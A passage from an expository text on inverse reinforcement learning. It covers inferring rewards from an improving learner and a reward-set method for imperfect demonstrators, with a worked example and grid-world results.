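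Suppose the first move leads either to a road, which earns 1 point per step forever, or into a pit, which earns nothing and can't be left. A learner that takes the road at once has no regret. The observer has to produce its first estimate before seeing anything, and if that estimate favours the pit, the loss is about T instead of the 3 given by the result. The result is therefore false as stated for tasks in which a mistake can't be undone. It needs a further condition, such as always being able to get back to the states the learner visits.

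The many-state result for Boltzmann learners has a full proof. It measures errors in the estimated values of actions, giving more weight to states the learner visits often, so it doesn't matter where the observer's own policy would lead. If the learner's errors in each state grow no faster than the square root of its visits there, and no action is too rare, the total error grows roughly as |S|√T.

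### A set of rewards instead of one

If behaviour can't single out one reward, an observer can report every reward that remains possible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit εₖ on how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps the rewards that satisfy

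best return under R − return of demonstrator k under R ≤ εₖ, for every k

When the environment is known, these conditions are linear. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the limits. The method does not assume an update rule or an order among the demonstrators.

An observer could treat successive policies of one learner as separate demonstrators. For the robot that first turned left 30% of the time and later 90%, let D be the reward for left minus the reward for right. Suppose the declared limits on lost reward are 0.5 for the early policy and 0.1 for the later one. If left is better, the early policy loses 0.7D, so D is at most 0.71. If right is better, the later policy loses 0.9 times the difference, so right is better by at most 0.11. D therefore lies between about −0.11 and 0.71.

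These conclusions are reliable only if the declared limits are correct. If left is worth 1 and right 0, the early policy loses 0.7, so a limit of 0.5 excludes the true reward. In a single-state task, the no-regret assumption could supply a valid limit, because it implies that the learner's average behaviour falls short of optimal by at most f(T)/T.

A constant reward always satisfies the conditions. To get a useful reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one in the set that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. They prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set if the limits stay the same. They also give conditions under which the set approaches the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to that policy.

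They tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where demonstrators used only the portals they knew. The comparison method was maximum entropy IRL, the noisy-expert approach that Gupta and colleagues used. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
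| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The demonstrators in the first two rows resemble a learner that discovers one portal at a time, and the last of them is optimal. In the other two rows, none of the demonstrators is good, but together they cover all the portals. The reward set uses this coverage, while the maximum entropy method hardly improves. Kim and colleagues declared the same limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so the method didn't need information about how good each one was.

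The limits are often unknown in practice, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on separate data. For a learner in training, that check requires some other evidence of what good behaviour looks like.
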